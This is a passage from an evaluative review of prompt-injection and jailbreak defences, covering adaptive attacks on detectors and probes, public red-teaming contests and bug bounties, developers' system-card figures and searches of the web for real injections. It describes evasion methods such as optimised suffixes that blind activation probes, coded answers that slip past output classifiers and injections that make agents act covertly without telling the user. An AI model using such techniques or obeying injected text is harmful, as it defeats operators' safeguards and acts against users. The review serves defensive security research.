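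The attack evaded DataSentinel every time, and the main model then performed the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as without the defence. In the published example, the added text redefines the task instead of telling the model to abandon it. The output is still a single label, so it gives no obvious sign of the attack.

The attacker failed almost completely at the start of training, then found a few texts that partly worked and improved quickly. A developer who stopped the test early would have reported that DataSentinel was robust.

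MELON compares the agent's tool calls with those from a second run that lacks the user's request. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded in 76% of scenarios without any information about MELON, because it happened to find texts that worked only in the run with the real request. With knowledge of how MELON worked, the attacker wrote text designed to behave differently in the two runs, and success rose to 95%. Keeping MELON secret had therefore lowered the success rate by only 19 percentage points in this test.

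### The contest

Nasr and colleagues also held an online contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Its 40 challenges covered ten models and five defences, including Prompt Guard 2, Protect AI's detector and MELON. Participants wrote text that the software placed in a tool's result, then watched the agent's reasoning and actions. The organisers hid the models' names and didn't tell participants that a defence might be present, so the participants had less information than the search program.

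The researchers could compare people with the automated search attack in 29 scenarios. The search attack succeeded in 20 of them (69%), and at least one person succeeded in each of the 29. Some of these scenarios tested defences that aren't detectors, so the 100% success rate for people isn't a result about detectors alone.

The comparison also favours people, because up to several hundred of them attempted each scenario, while the program ran only once. Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the program did better than the other two. Several independent runs of the program might therefore have closed much of the gap. Even so, a defence that resists one automated attacker may fail when many people try to break it.

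The share of individual submissions that succeeded was much lower, often under 10%, and it sometimes rose when a detector was present. With Prompt Guard 2, it rose on five of the six models tested, including from 9.3% to 23.8% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The detector is unlikely to have helped the attackers, since the share depends partly on how often people resubmitted shorter versions of texts that already worked. They did this because a success earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens used.

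With MELON, by contrast, the success rate per submission fell on five of six models, including a drop from 11.1% to 0.4% on Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning. MELON was apparently a real obstacle for people who didn't know about it. The published rates are 0.0% for three challenges with a defence, although the researchers say that participants beat every challenge. The zeros may come from rounding, or from the contest's stricter rule that the agent also had to finish the user's task.

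### What a 90% success rate means for an operator

The 90% is the share of scenarios in which at least one of up to 800 attempts worked, so it doesn't mean that the detector stops only one attack in ten. A system that stopped 99% of independent attempts would still fail at least once in nearly every scenario if the attacker made all 800.

With a constant 1% chance of success per attempt, half of the attackers would have needed 69 attempts or more. The real attackers did better. In the successful scenarios on Gemini, the median was 13 queries without a defence, 21 with Prompt Guard 2, 22 with Model Armor, 30 with Protect AI's detector and 46 with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues state that they were testing whether each defence could be broken, not measuring how hard it was to break. The query counts are still a rough guide to the effort required, and they suggest that most of these detectors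 added a few dozen attempts at most.

An attacker can easily make a few dozen attempts on their own copy of an agent, but the same attempts on a live system may reveal the attack. For example, if an attacker needs 46 emails to get one past a finance department's assistant, any of the 45 failed emails could make the staff suspicious.

For some operators, the confidence score is the least realistic part of the set-up. An attacker can calculate the score of a detector that anyone can download, but if a company trained its detector on its own data and never published it, the attacker would see only the agent's behaviour, or nothing at all. Some attacks that work on a public detector would probably work on the private one too, but this study doesn't show how many. People in the contest succeeded without scores, which partly answers the objection.

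Nasr and colleagues say that detectors have practical value because they are easy to deploy and block some unsophisticated attacks, but their results support this for only some of the products. The fixed attack is extremely unsophisticated, and PIGuard and MELON stopped it. Prompt Guard 2 and Model Armor barely reduced its success on Gemini, from 30% to 26% and 28% respectively.

The study is therefore strong evidence that a good score on fixed prompts is a poor guide to how a detector will perform against a determined attacker. It is much weaker evidence about how many attacks a detector would stop in ordinary traffic, where most attackers may copy an old prompt and give up after a few tries. It covers models from 2025, and both the agents and the models that write the attacks have changed since.

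### Developers who report that their detectors hold up

Some developers published more encouraging results in 2026. Zhang and colleagues, for example, tested SelfGrader, the LLM judge that calculates an average grade from digit probabilities, against three programs that rewrite jailbreaks in response to failures. They report that the attacks' average success rate was about 40 percentage points lower with SelfGrader than with Llama Guard, and 25 points lower than with a guard model that reasons before it answers. SelfGrader wrongly blocked about 1.9% of harmless prompts.

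These attackers were more limited than the ones Nasr and colleagues used. One program could make 200 queries per target, and another worked through at most five rounds. The query limit may not have been decisive, since most of the successful searches on AgentDojo needed fewer than 100 queries. The feedback attackers got from each attempt matters more, because without feedback from the detector they can't tell whether rewording an attack has made it less likely to be flagged. The paper is inconsistent about this feedback. Its results section describes feedback from both the detector and the protected model, but its description of the attacks mentions only the protected model.

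A fourth test did target the detector. A program tried random changes to a suffix to make the detector more likely to let the prompt through. No prompts got past SelfGrader, while 47% got past Llama Guard.

The way SelfGrader combines its two grades, one for harmfulness and one for harmlessness, may explain part of this result. The attack searched for suffixes that favour the digit 0. A suffix that pushes both grades towards 0 makes the text look less harmful but also less harmless, and these effects largely cancel. This is an advantage over a judge that gives only one grade. But an attacker who knew the formula would be a harder test, because they would search for a suffix that lowers the harmfulness grade and raises the harmlessness grade.

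*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that also adapts. One check compares each prompt with about 2,400 known jailbreaks and with summaries of 30 papers on attack techniques, and a second compares the model's answer with examples of harmful answers. When the first check misses a jailbreak and the second catches it, the software adds the prompt to its collection. In a test that began with an empty collection, the first check's detection rate rose from 3% to 80% after about 90 attacks.

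The updates are limited because the software learns only from attacks that the second check catches. In a test on successful jailbreaks, the second check caught 15.9% of those that the first had missed.

Using its full collection, GuardrailAgent detected, before the model answered, 93.1% of jailbreaks aimed at the small model ChatGLM3-6B. Chang and colleagues then ran two tests that they call adaptive. In the first, they added five standard injection texts to the jailbreaks, and detection fell to 85.9% at worst. This was closer to a static test, because the texts were the same for every prompt and nobody revised them after a failure.

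The second test started from 1,440 jailbreaks. A language model replaced words with synonyms for up to 20 rounds, until a prompt no longer resembled the known ones closely enough to trigger that part of the detector. The results were:

- 232 prompts (16.1%) got past the comparison with known jailbreaks.
- 48 (3.3%) also got past the comparison with attack techniques.
- 20 (1.4%) then produced a successful jailbreak.

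Without any rewording, 6.9% of the prompts had got past the first check and 4.9% had succeeded. The rewording was meant to strengthen the attack, but it cut the success rate by more than two-thirds. The attack revised its text against one component and ignored the other. Chang and colleagues suggest that rewording a prompt to avoid the comparison may also weaken the jailbreak. This is plausible, but a sensible attacker would notice the failure and send the original. An adaptive attack should do at least as well as the fixed attack it starts from, and one that does worse can't be used to judge how the detector would perform against a competent attacker.

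Other results in the paper are more informative. PAIR is a program that repeatedly rewrites a jailbreak in response to the protected model's answers. GuardrailAgent missed between 23% and 30% of PAIR's prompts, depending on the model, even though PAIR wasn't set up to evade the detector. It caught every prompt from several attacks that reuse a template. Chang and colleagues chose old protected models that were easy to attack so that the detector's contribution would be visible.

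### Training probes on attacks against them

Attackers can evade activation probes by changing the activations the probes read, even though they can't instruct a probe to report nothing. Jahed and Alouani (2026), in *Bypassing Prompt Injection Detectors through Evasive Injections*, showed this for TaskTracker, which compares a model's activations before and after the model reads outside text. With full access to the model and its five probes, they found a single suffix that made all five probes miss 94% of injections on Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, and over 99% on Llama 3 8B.

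An attack counted as successful if it fooled the probes, whether or not the model obeyed the injection. On Phi-3, the suffix often made the model ignore the user's request and write about words in the suffix instead. That disrupts the application, but it may be useless to an attacker who wants a particular email sent. The figures therefore aren't comparable with those from AgentDojo, where an attack succeeded only if the agent completed the attacker's task.

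Jahed and Alouani hardened the probes on Phi-3 by generating many suffixes, adding them at random to the training examples, and training new probes on the resulting activations. They tested the new probes on ten suffixes that were not used in training. All five new probes flagged between 80% and 99% of the injections, depending on the suffix, while the original probes almost never did. When an alarm required only three of the five, the new probes caught at least 98.8%.

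Jahed and Alouani say the new probes maintained their performance on harmless inputs, but the false-positive rate under the three-of-five rule rose from 5.7% to 14.8%. One cause is the probe on the first layer, which now flagged almost every input and so almost always counted toward an alarm. That probe was already unreliable before the hardening, and an operator who dropped it might keep most of the benefit with fewer false alarms.

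The ten test suffixes were new, but they came from the same method as the earlier ones and targeted the original probes. The test shows that the hardened probes recognise more attacks of a familiar kind, but not whether they resist attacks aimed at them. Jahed and Alouani did try such attacks and describe the probes as extremely resistant, but they give no success rate or number of attempts. Their result is promising, and other researchers should repeat it with a different attack method.

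### When thousands of attacks use the same trick

Developers often use successful attacks from an automated tool as training data. Research from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology suggests that this works only if the attacks are varied. Zorz (2026) reports the experiment in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* for Help Net Security.

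The researchers ran two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282. The researchers then retrained one copy of the model on each tool's working attacks and tested both copies with three attacks that neither copy had been trained on.

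The copy trained on more attacks did worse. The most successful of the three attacks hijacked it on 19 of 40 tasks (47.5%), compared with 11 (27.5%) for the other copy. That difference could be partly luck, but according to Zorz, the larger collection of attacks gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups the researchers tried, which makes pure chance less likely. The researchers picked those 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them, so the rates are much higher than they would be on typical tasks.

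The researchers attribute this to an attack tool's tendency to reuse a trick once it works. Both tools reward variety, but they measure it by differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had found that the tool could earn this reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on thousands of such variants may learn to resist a few tricks very well but remain vulnerable to the rest.

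The experiment retrained agents, not detectors, but the same problem probably affects both. Suppose a developer collects 10,000 injections, of which 9,500 claim that the user's task is already finished. A classifier that recognises only that claim would catch 95% of them. If the developer tests it on a random tenth of the collection, the detection rate will again be about 95%, and the developer won't learn that it misses every other technique. The suffixes that Jahed and Alouani used to train their probes may be similarly repetitive, since one method produced them all.

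The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attack tool an extra reward for finding a new technique. It also trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. After this training, standard attacks succeeded in under 0.5% of attempts on average, but attackers that kept revising their text for about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. The hardened Qwen3-4B completed 65% of ordinary tasks, compared with 62% for the original, so it hadn't become safer by refusing tasks.

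## Competitions, bug bounties and developers' red-team reports

A laboratory usually tests a detector with a handful of attackers and one or two attack programs. A competition or a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders for the flaws they find, can bring in hundreds of people with different ideas. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, people beat every scenario, including nine in which the automated search had failed. Other organisers have collected hundreds of thousands of attempts, and their results include the best evidence that a detector can withstand determined attackers. But success rates depend heavily on what the organisers pay for and what they tell contestants.

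### How prizes and rules shape the results

*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), argues that contests are useful because contestants, like real attackers, keep looking for new methods and tailor them to their target.

Contestants also stop when further work won't earn them more money. In one bounty, Anthropic paid for any answer with half the detail an unguarded model would give, so contestants had no financial reason to complete a half-detailed answer. The prizes can be small, too. A contest on indirect injection offered $40,000 in prizes to 464 participants, an average of about $86 each. Someone who expects to steal a company's payments might work much longer on a single email.

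The organisers also need people with the right skills. The security company Gray Swan runs Arena, a public platform on which people compete to break AI models. When it opened in 2024, most targets were chatbots, and the top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, thinks attacking agents takes much more technical expertise and that fewer people are now able and willing to do it. A falling success rate could therefore partly reflect weaker attackers.

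A contest that nobody wins is also hard to interpret. Willison (2026) describes a challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his AI assistant and try to make it leak a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and all failed. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with a short list of rules about what it must never do in response to an email. Yet in Anthropic's tests, a single attack on the same model succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model was operating a graphical interface without added safeguards. The 6,000 failures are good evidence about that assistant and that secret, but weak evidence about the model in other applications.

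### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The most successful detector in a public bounty had a narrow task. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trained classifiers to stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers were mainly concerned with universal jailbreaks, which extract detailed answers to nearly all questions in such a field. A novice would need many correct answers to complete a complex process, so a method that keeps working is more dangerous than one that works once.

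Training begins with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the permitted list includes high-school chemistry and common medicines, and the forbidden list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes questions and answers for each category. Software then translates and paraphrases these examples or disguises them with known jailbreak techniques, and a language model writes further attacks. The developers add harmless text from other sources to limit false alarms. They can cover a new danger by changing the list and generating new training data.

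The system has two classifiers, both fine-tuned language models. The input classifier reads the prompt. It also learns to block attempts to agree on a code with the model, since a coded answer might be meaningless without the prompt. After each token the model writes, the output classifier scores how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the application cuts the answer off if the score exceeds the threshold.

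Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, and about 183 took an active part. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. A language model graded each answer against a list of points taken from an unguarded model's answers, and an answer counted if its score was at least half the unguarded model's.

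None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions at that level, although nine answered more than six. When answers had to be as detailed as an unguarded model's, no report answered more than five.

This prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, too much for any company to use it, and a detector that blocks so much can stop attacks much more easily. The grading was also weak. In the best reports, attackers tended to reword questions so that they sounded harmless, or to elicit very long answers that earned points without much dangerous detail. One report seemed to show a universal jailbreak, but the attacker had benefited from a software fault that released up to 128 tokens after the output classifier flagged the output.

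Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%, but the bug bounty participants never attacked this version. The paper's abstract gives the hours of attack and the small rise in refusals close together, so a reader could easily assume that both figures describe the same detector.

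### Judging the question and the answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports another bounty, this time on Anthropic's own version of the two-classifier system. Attackers found 13 high-risk breaks, meaning methods that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in half the detail an unguarded model would give. Four of these got answers to all eight, and attackers reported spending an average of 27 hours on each of the four. Some attackers scattered pieces of a harmful request through harmless text. Others had the model disguise its answer with innocent words that the output classifier couldn't interpret without seeing the question.

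Anthropic's researchers replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt that produced it. This improved detection but cost 50% more to run, so they put a smaller classifier in front of it that passed on only the exchanges it flagged, about 10% of traffic. In the final version, an activation probe on the protected model does this first check. It escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and the system gives the two scores almost equal weight.

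Training the probe was awkward because each label describes a whole exchange, while the probe has to give a score at every token. A harmful answer may open with several harmless sentences, and a probe that learned to flag those would also stop harmless answers with the same opening. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens and weight the training error at token t by

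wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ)

where z̄ is the averaged score and the sum covers the tokens of the exchange. A token with an averaged score of 3 gets about 400 times the weight of one with a score of −3. The probe can therefore score a harmless opening as harmless at almost no cost in training, while a confident false alarm costs it a great deal.

On recorded attacks, the probe's scores and the Haiku classifier's scores were less correlated than those of two text-reading classifiers. This helps explain why the probe and the Haiku classifier together caught more attacks than either did alone. However, the pair had a higher rate of alarms on harmless scientific requests.

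| Version | Attackers' queries | High-risk breaks | Breaks per million queries | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two text classifiers in stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

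Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version, and none got the model to answer all eight questions. If the previous generation added about 23.7% to the cost of running a model, as in the 2025 paper, the final version would add less than 1%. Its refusal rate over a month of live traffic was 0.05%. The researchers compare this with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own figure for the previous generation is 0.073%, so the real improvement is probably much smaller than it seems.

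A single break is also too few to show that the final version is the most robust. If it were no better than the previous generation, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 breaks on average, and the chance of seeing one or none would be about 12%. This calculation assumes the queries are independent, which they aren't. There is better evidence that reading the whole exchange helps, since the three newer versions together had eight breaks in 993,000 queries, less than half the previous generation's rate. But Anthropic changed the prizes and half the questions during these bounties, so even that comparison is rough.

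Experts working outside the bounty have nevertheless found universal jailbreaks for one of the newer versions, with considerable effort.

### Microsoft's contest with a mail assistant

Microsoft's LLMail-Inject challenge tested detectors on a task much closer to the invoice example. According to Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge* (2025), the aim was to improve defences against indirect injection and raise awareness of the attacks. A contestant sent one email to a simulated user, whose assistant then summarised recent mail or answered a question about it. The email had to make the assistant send a particular message to an outside address. In the hardest version, that message had to include a profit forecast from another email.

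The assistant ran on either Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, or OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. It faced one of five defences:

- Prompt Shields, Microsoft's commercial text classifier.
- TaskTracker, the probe that scores changes in a model's activations.
- An LLM judge.
- Spotlighting, which marks the emails as data and tells the model not to follow instructions in them. It raises no alarms.
- All four together.

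*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports 461,640 attempts by 839 participants over two phases. Contestants knew which defence they faced and how it worked. They couldn't read the assistant's answer, but the software showed them which steps had succeeded, and failed attempts carried no penalty.

In the first phase, about 3,000 of 371,000 attempts (under 1%) evaded detection and completed the goal. Another 21,400 would have completed the goal but were detected. The defences therefore flagged about 88% of the emails that worked on the assistant. The rate for the detectors alone was probably higher, because some of these emails faced only spotlighting.

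The emails that evaded detection were also less effective at controlling the assistant, which tried to send mail in 4% of those cases, compared with 19% of the cases that raised an alarm. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that wording that hides an attack also weakens it. Some of the undetected emails may have been half-hearted attempts, which would widen the gap.

The 1% is a poor measure of the risk from one persistent attacker, because teams often sent hundreds of versions before one worked, and all the failures count in the total. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore also calculate the share of teams that eventually beat each challenge. The table gives this share for the hardest task on GPT-4o-mini. Its last column gives the average number of failures before a team's first success, among teams that succeeded, across all tasks and both models.

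| Defence | Teams that succeeded | Failures before first success |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% | 89 |
| Spotlighting | 53% | Not reported |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 |
| LLM judge | 32% | 506 |
| All together | 17% | Not reported |

Teams varied widely around the averages in the last column, with a standard deviation of 948 for the judge, so some needed only a few attempts.

After the contest, the researchers ran each detector on about 25,000 first-phase emails that had made the assistant send mail. The judge caught 99.4% of them and the original text classifier 60.4%. Most of these emails were written to beat some other defence, so this was close to a static test for the judge. That is why its result looks far better than in the contest, where about a third of teams got past it on the hardest task. The judge raised no false alarms on synthetic emails, but real mail may be harder.

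For the second phase, Microsoft updated the detectors, changed the judge's prompt and added a filter against rewordings of earlier attacks. No one beat the combined defences on GPT-4o-mini in that phase. This is encouraging for layered detection, but the second phase had only about a quarter as many attempts as the first, and it is impossible to tell which changes helped because Microsoft made them all at once.

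### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Gray Swan's contests are larger but mostly test the models themselves. Gray Swan (2025) reported 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successful breaks against 22 models in a contest it ran with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. A later contest, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, focused on hidden instructions. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyse about 272,000 attempts on 13 models; 8,648 of the attempts succeeded.

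An attack had to make the agent carry out a harmful action without mentioning it in its final answer to the user. For example, an agent sorting a user's email might mark an email about an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so a user who reads only the summary would have no reason to suspect anything.

The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so there was no sign that contestants were running out of attacks.

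The most successful technique imitated the model's own reasoning, which fits the confusion about roles that Ye and colleagues measured. Another template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes, and all 63 attacks based on it came from one person. A count of successful attacks can therefore greatly overstate how many different weaknesses a contest found. Zorz describes the same problem with automated tools.

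Dziemian and colleagues also replayed some of the successful attacks on other models. The 44 that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model, while none of those that had succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. For a developer training a detector, a few successful attacks on a robust model may be more useful than thousands on a weak one.

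The researchers call their rates an upper bound on what a single injected text can achieve, because contestants could read the whole conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action to trigger. This accounts for what an attacker knows, but a more skilled attacker can do better with the same information. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to find injections by having it compete with models that learn to resist them. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that on a copy of this arena, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while people had succeeded in only a small share of the same scenarios.

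In October 2026, Gray Swan launched a larger contest called Indirect Prompt Injection Black, with $300,000 in prizes. Kahn reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI paid for the prizes, and that Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios each week until 2 November. The bigger prizes should attract more serious effort. But these contests aren't fully independent, because several of the sponsors make the models that such contests rank, and Gray Swan also tests models for them before release.

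### What developers report about their own models

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish system cards, which are reports on a new model's abilities and safety tests. The figures below are the developers' own unless stated otherwise. The developer chooses which tests to publish and which safeguards to switch on, even when an outside company supplies the attacks.

Anthropic gives the most detail. VentureBeat's article on the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 presents Anthropic as the only developer that publishes such numbers. When the model operated a graphical interface, attackers who could make 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without added safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without added safeguards.

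Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 followed in May 2026. VentureBeat reports that when the model was coding, Gray Swan's adaptive attack program succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts without safeguards and 2.09% with them. The newer model seems unlikely to be so much worse than Opus 4.6 at resisting attacks while coding. The attacks or the environment were probably harder, so readers can't track progress by comparing one card with the next.

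*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a comparison from Anthropic's card for Opus 5. The comparison uses a Gray Swan test of indirect injection in which each attacker had 15 attempts.

| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
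| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

OpenAI's own figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are very different from Anthropic's 20%. Help Net Security reports that the model failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections and scored over 97% on several tests of indirect injection. The 0.05% is a rate per attempt for a different kind of attack, and OpenAI had used the attacker to train the model. Anthropic's 20% allows 15 attempts by an attacker that may not have been used in the model's training. Both figures could be accurate, and each makes the company that published it look good.

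The comparable figures for Google come from outside the company. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates of up to 92% for a group of models including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, in a Gray Swan test that Anthropic published. In the replays by Dziemian and colleagues, 16% of the selected attacks worked on Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Neither result separates the model's own resistance from the effect of any safeguards Google adds in its products.

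The number of attempts matters as much as the choice of model. In the test The Decoder describes, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the rate would be 38% after ten attempts and over 99% after 100. The measured rates are lower, which suggests that the model resists some tasks almost completely and fails quickly at others. Operators can't learn from a single average which group their own application resembles.

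The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. If these were a random sample of the attacks the agent will face, the attacks' true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence. The result is still impressive, and recent models resist injections much better than those of 2025. As models improve, a separate detector has fewer successful attacks to stop, but it raises just as many false alarms.

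### Why a narrow detector may hold up better

Anthropic's weapons classifiers withstood most attacks from a bug bounty while refusing about one ordinary request in 2,000. No prompt injection detector has a comparable record, and there are good reasons to expect the difference to last.

The weapons classifiers look for content that is dangerous no matter who asks for it, while an injection detector has to determine whether the user wants the action. Very few people ask a chatbot how to purify a restricted chemical, so the classifier can treat the whole subject as suspect without bothering many users. Business email, by contrast, is full of requests to forward, approve and pay, which Abdelnabi and colleagues think is why text classifiers did so badly on it. A narrow detector's false alarms fall on a small group of users, and Sharma and colleagues found that those from their classifiers were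 more noticeable on questions about chemistry.

Someone seeking weapons information also has to get a long, accurate answer past a classifier that reads it. Disguising the answer can make it less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions with two such disguises, its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. An injection may need only one short, ordinary-looking email, so disguise is much less of a handicap for the attacker.

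Someone making a weapon also needs to succeed repeatedly, while someone diverting a payment needs to succeed only once. In a simplified model by Sharma and colleagues, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a ten-step process, so the chance of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. The steps in a real process aren't independent, and a universal jailbreak is dangerous because it would work on most of them.

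This last difference affects how the researchers counted successes. Extracting a detailed answer to one of Anthropic's questions did not count as a high-risk break, whereas a single forwarded email counted as a complete success in Microsoft's contest. In the 2025 bounty, over 30 reports contained answers to the easiest of the ten questions. If Anthropic had counted each as a successful attack, its classifiers would look considerably less secure, though still more secure than Microsoft's text classifier.

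Differences in effort may also explain some of the gap. Anthropic could read its model's activations, generate as much training data as it wanted and rebuild its classifiers after each round of attacks. Few companies have put that much work into an injection detector. A company that did might get better results by narrowing the task, for example by training a detector only on attempts to change payment details. Even then, the text alone may not show which requests are genuine.

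## Evidence from live systems and reported incidents

Contests show what people can do when paid to attack, but not how often people attack working applications or how skilled real attackers are. Researchers can start looking for real attacks on the public web, because anyone can download archived copies and search them for injections.

### Google's search of the web

In April 2026, Google published *AI threats in the wild*, which describes a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl. This public archive holds monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages, mostly static English-language pages, including blogs, forums and comments. It omits sites that require a login or block crawlers, so it contains very little social media.

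The search began with a program that looked for familiar phrases, such as those telling an AI to ignore its instructions. Google's Gemini model then classified the suspicious text by its purpose and by whether it fit the rest of the page, and people reviewed the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, and many were research papers or security articles about prompt injection.

Google sorted most of the real injections into these groups:

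- Pranks, such as invisible text that tells an assistant to change its tone.
- Guidance from a site's author, asking AI summaries to include useful context.
- Search manipulation, in which a business tries to get assistants to recommend it over others. Marketing software seems to have written at least one of these.
- Attempts to keep AI agents away. Some sites simply ask them to leave, while one sends them to a page that never finishes loading.
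- Data theft. Google found only a few attempts, and the one it shows was a website author's experiment.
- Destruction, such as telling an agent to delete every file on the user's computer. Google thinks the example it shows was unlikely to work.

Google found no significant number of advanced attacks like those researchers published in 2025, and it takes this as a sign that attackers weren't yet using that research at scale.

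Google also scanned several snapshots of the archive and found that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It doesn't give the underlying counts, so this could be a rise from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. It also doesn't say whether it counted pages or sites, or whether it adjusted for the size of each snapshot. If it counted pages, one site owner who added the same text to hundreds of pages could account for much of the rise.

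### A second search, with counts

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) counted prompt injections on web pages in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched for 3,963 phrases in about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, a sample of 1.2 billion pages on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). The phrases appeared on 20,350 pages. Two reviewers checked the matches, partly in groups of similar text, and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000.

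The other 10,674 pages were false alarms, or about one in every 112,000 pages searched. Very few detectors have such a low false-positive rate, but real injections were just as rare, so more than half of the flagged pages were harmless, an example of the base-rate problem.

The researchers added 3,312 injections from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan servers connected to the internet. They searched those services only for known phrases, so the combined set of 15,387 shows what injections are meant to do but not how common they are. One injection can have several purposes.

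| Aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it write nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Identifying AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replacing the AI's task for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, source or job applicant | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

Site operators had put 78% of the injections on their own pages, usually to interfere with programs that copy web content. A note telling an AI not to copy someone's profile counts as an injection because it works against the intent of whoever runs the copying program, but few people would call its author an attacker. The 13 attempts at data theft make up less than 0.1% of the total, and nine of them targeted only the system prompt.

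The security company Forcepoint found more worrying examples in its own search. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026), one page contained complete instructions for an agent to make a PayPal payment, and another contained text meant to direct payments to a donation link. Neither Forcepoint nor Google found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

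Identical wording on several sites may come from organised tools, as Forcepoint argues, but it is weak evidence of organisation because people also copy jokes and tips from each other. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections they identified, most of which had nothing to do with crime.

### How often the injections work

Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of the injections they had found and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. They supplied each page in four formats and checked all 5,200 results by hand. The models followed the injection in 81 cases (1.6%).

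Models obeyed injected instructions 3.9% of the time when they received only the page's plain text (8% for small models), but 1.1% of the time when they received its HTML, which can show that a passage was invisible to human readers. Part of the drop came from models giving no usable answer for 20.3% of the HTML pages, which were often too long for them.

In six cases, a model warned that the page contained an injection and followed it anyway. An application that treats such a warning as proof of safety would wrongly judge these cases safe.

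The 1.6% figure applies to mostly crude injections on a task where the model can only write a summary, so it is weak evidence of what a careful attacker could do to an agent that sends email.

### What a search for known phrases misses

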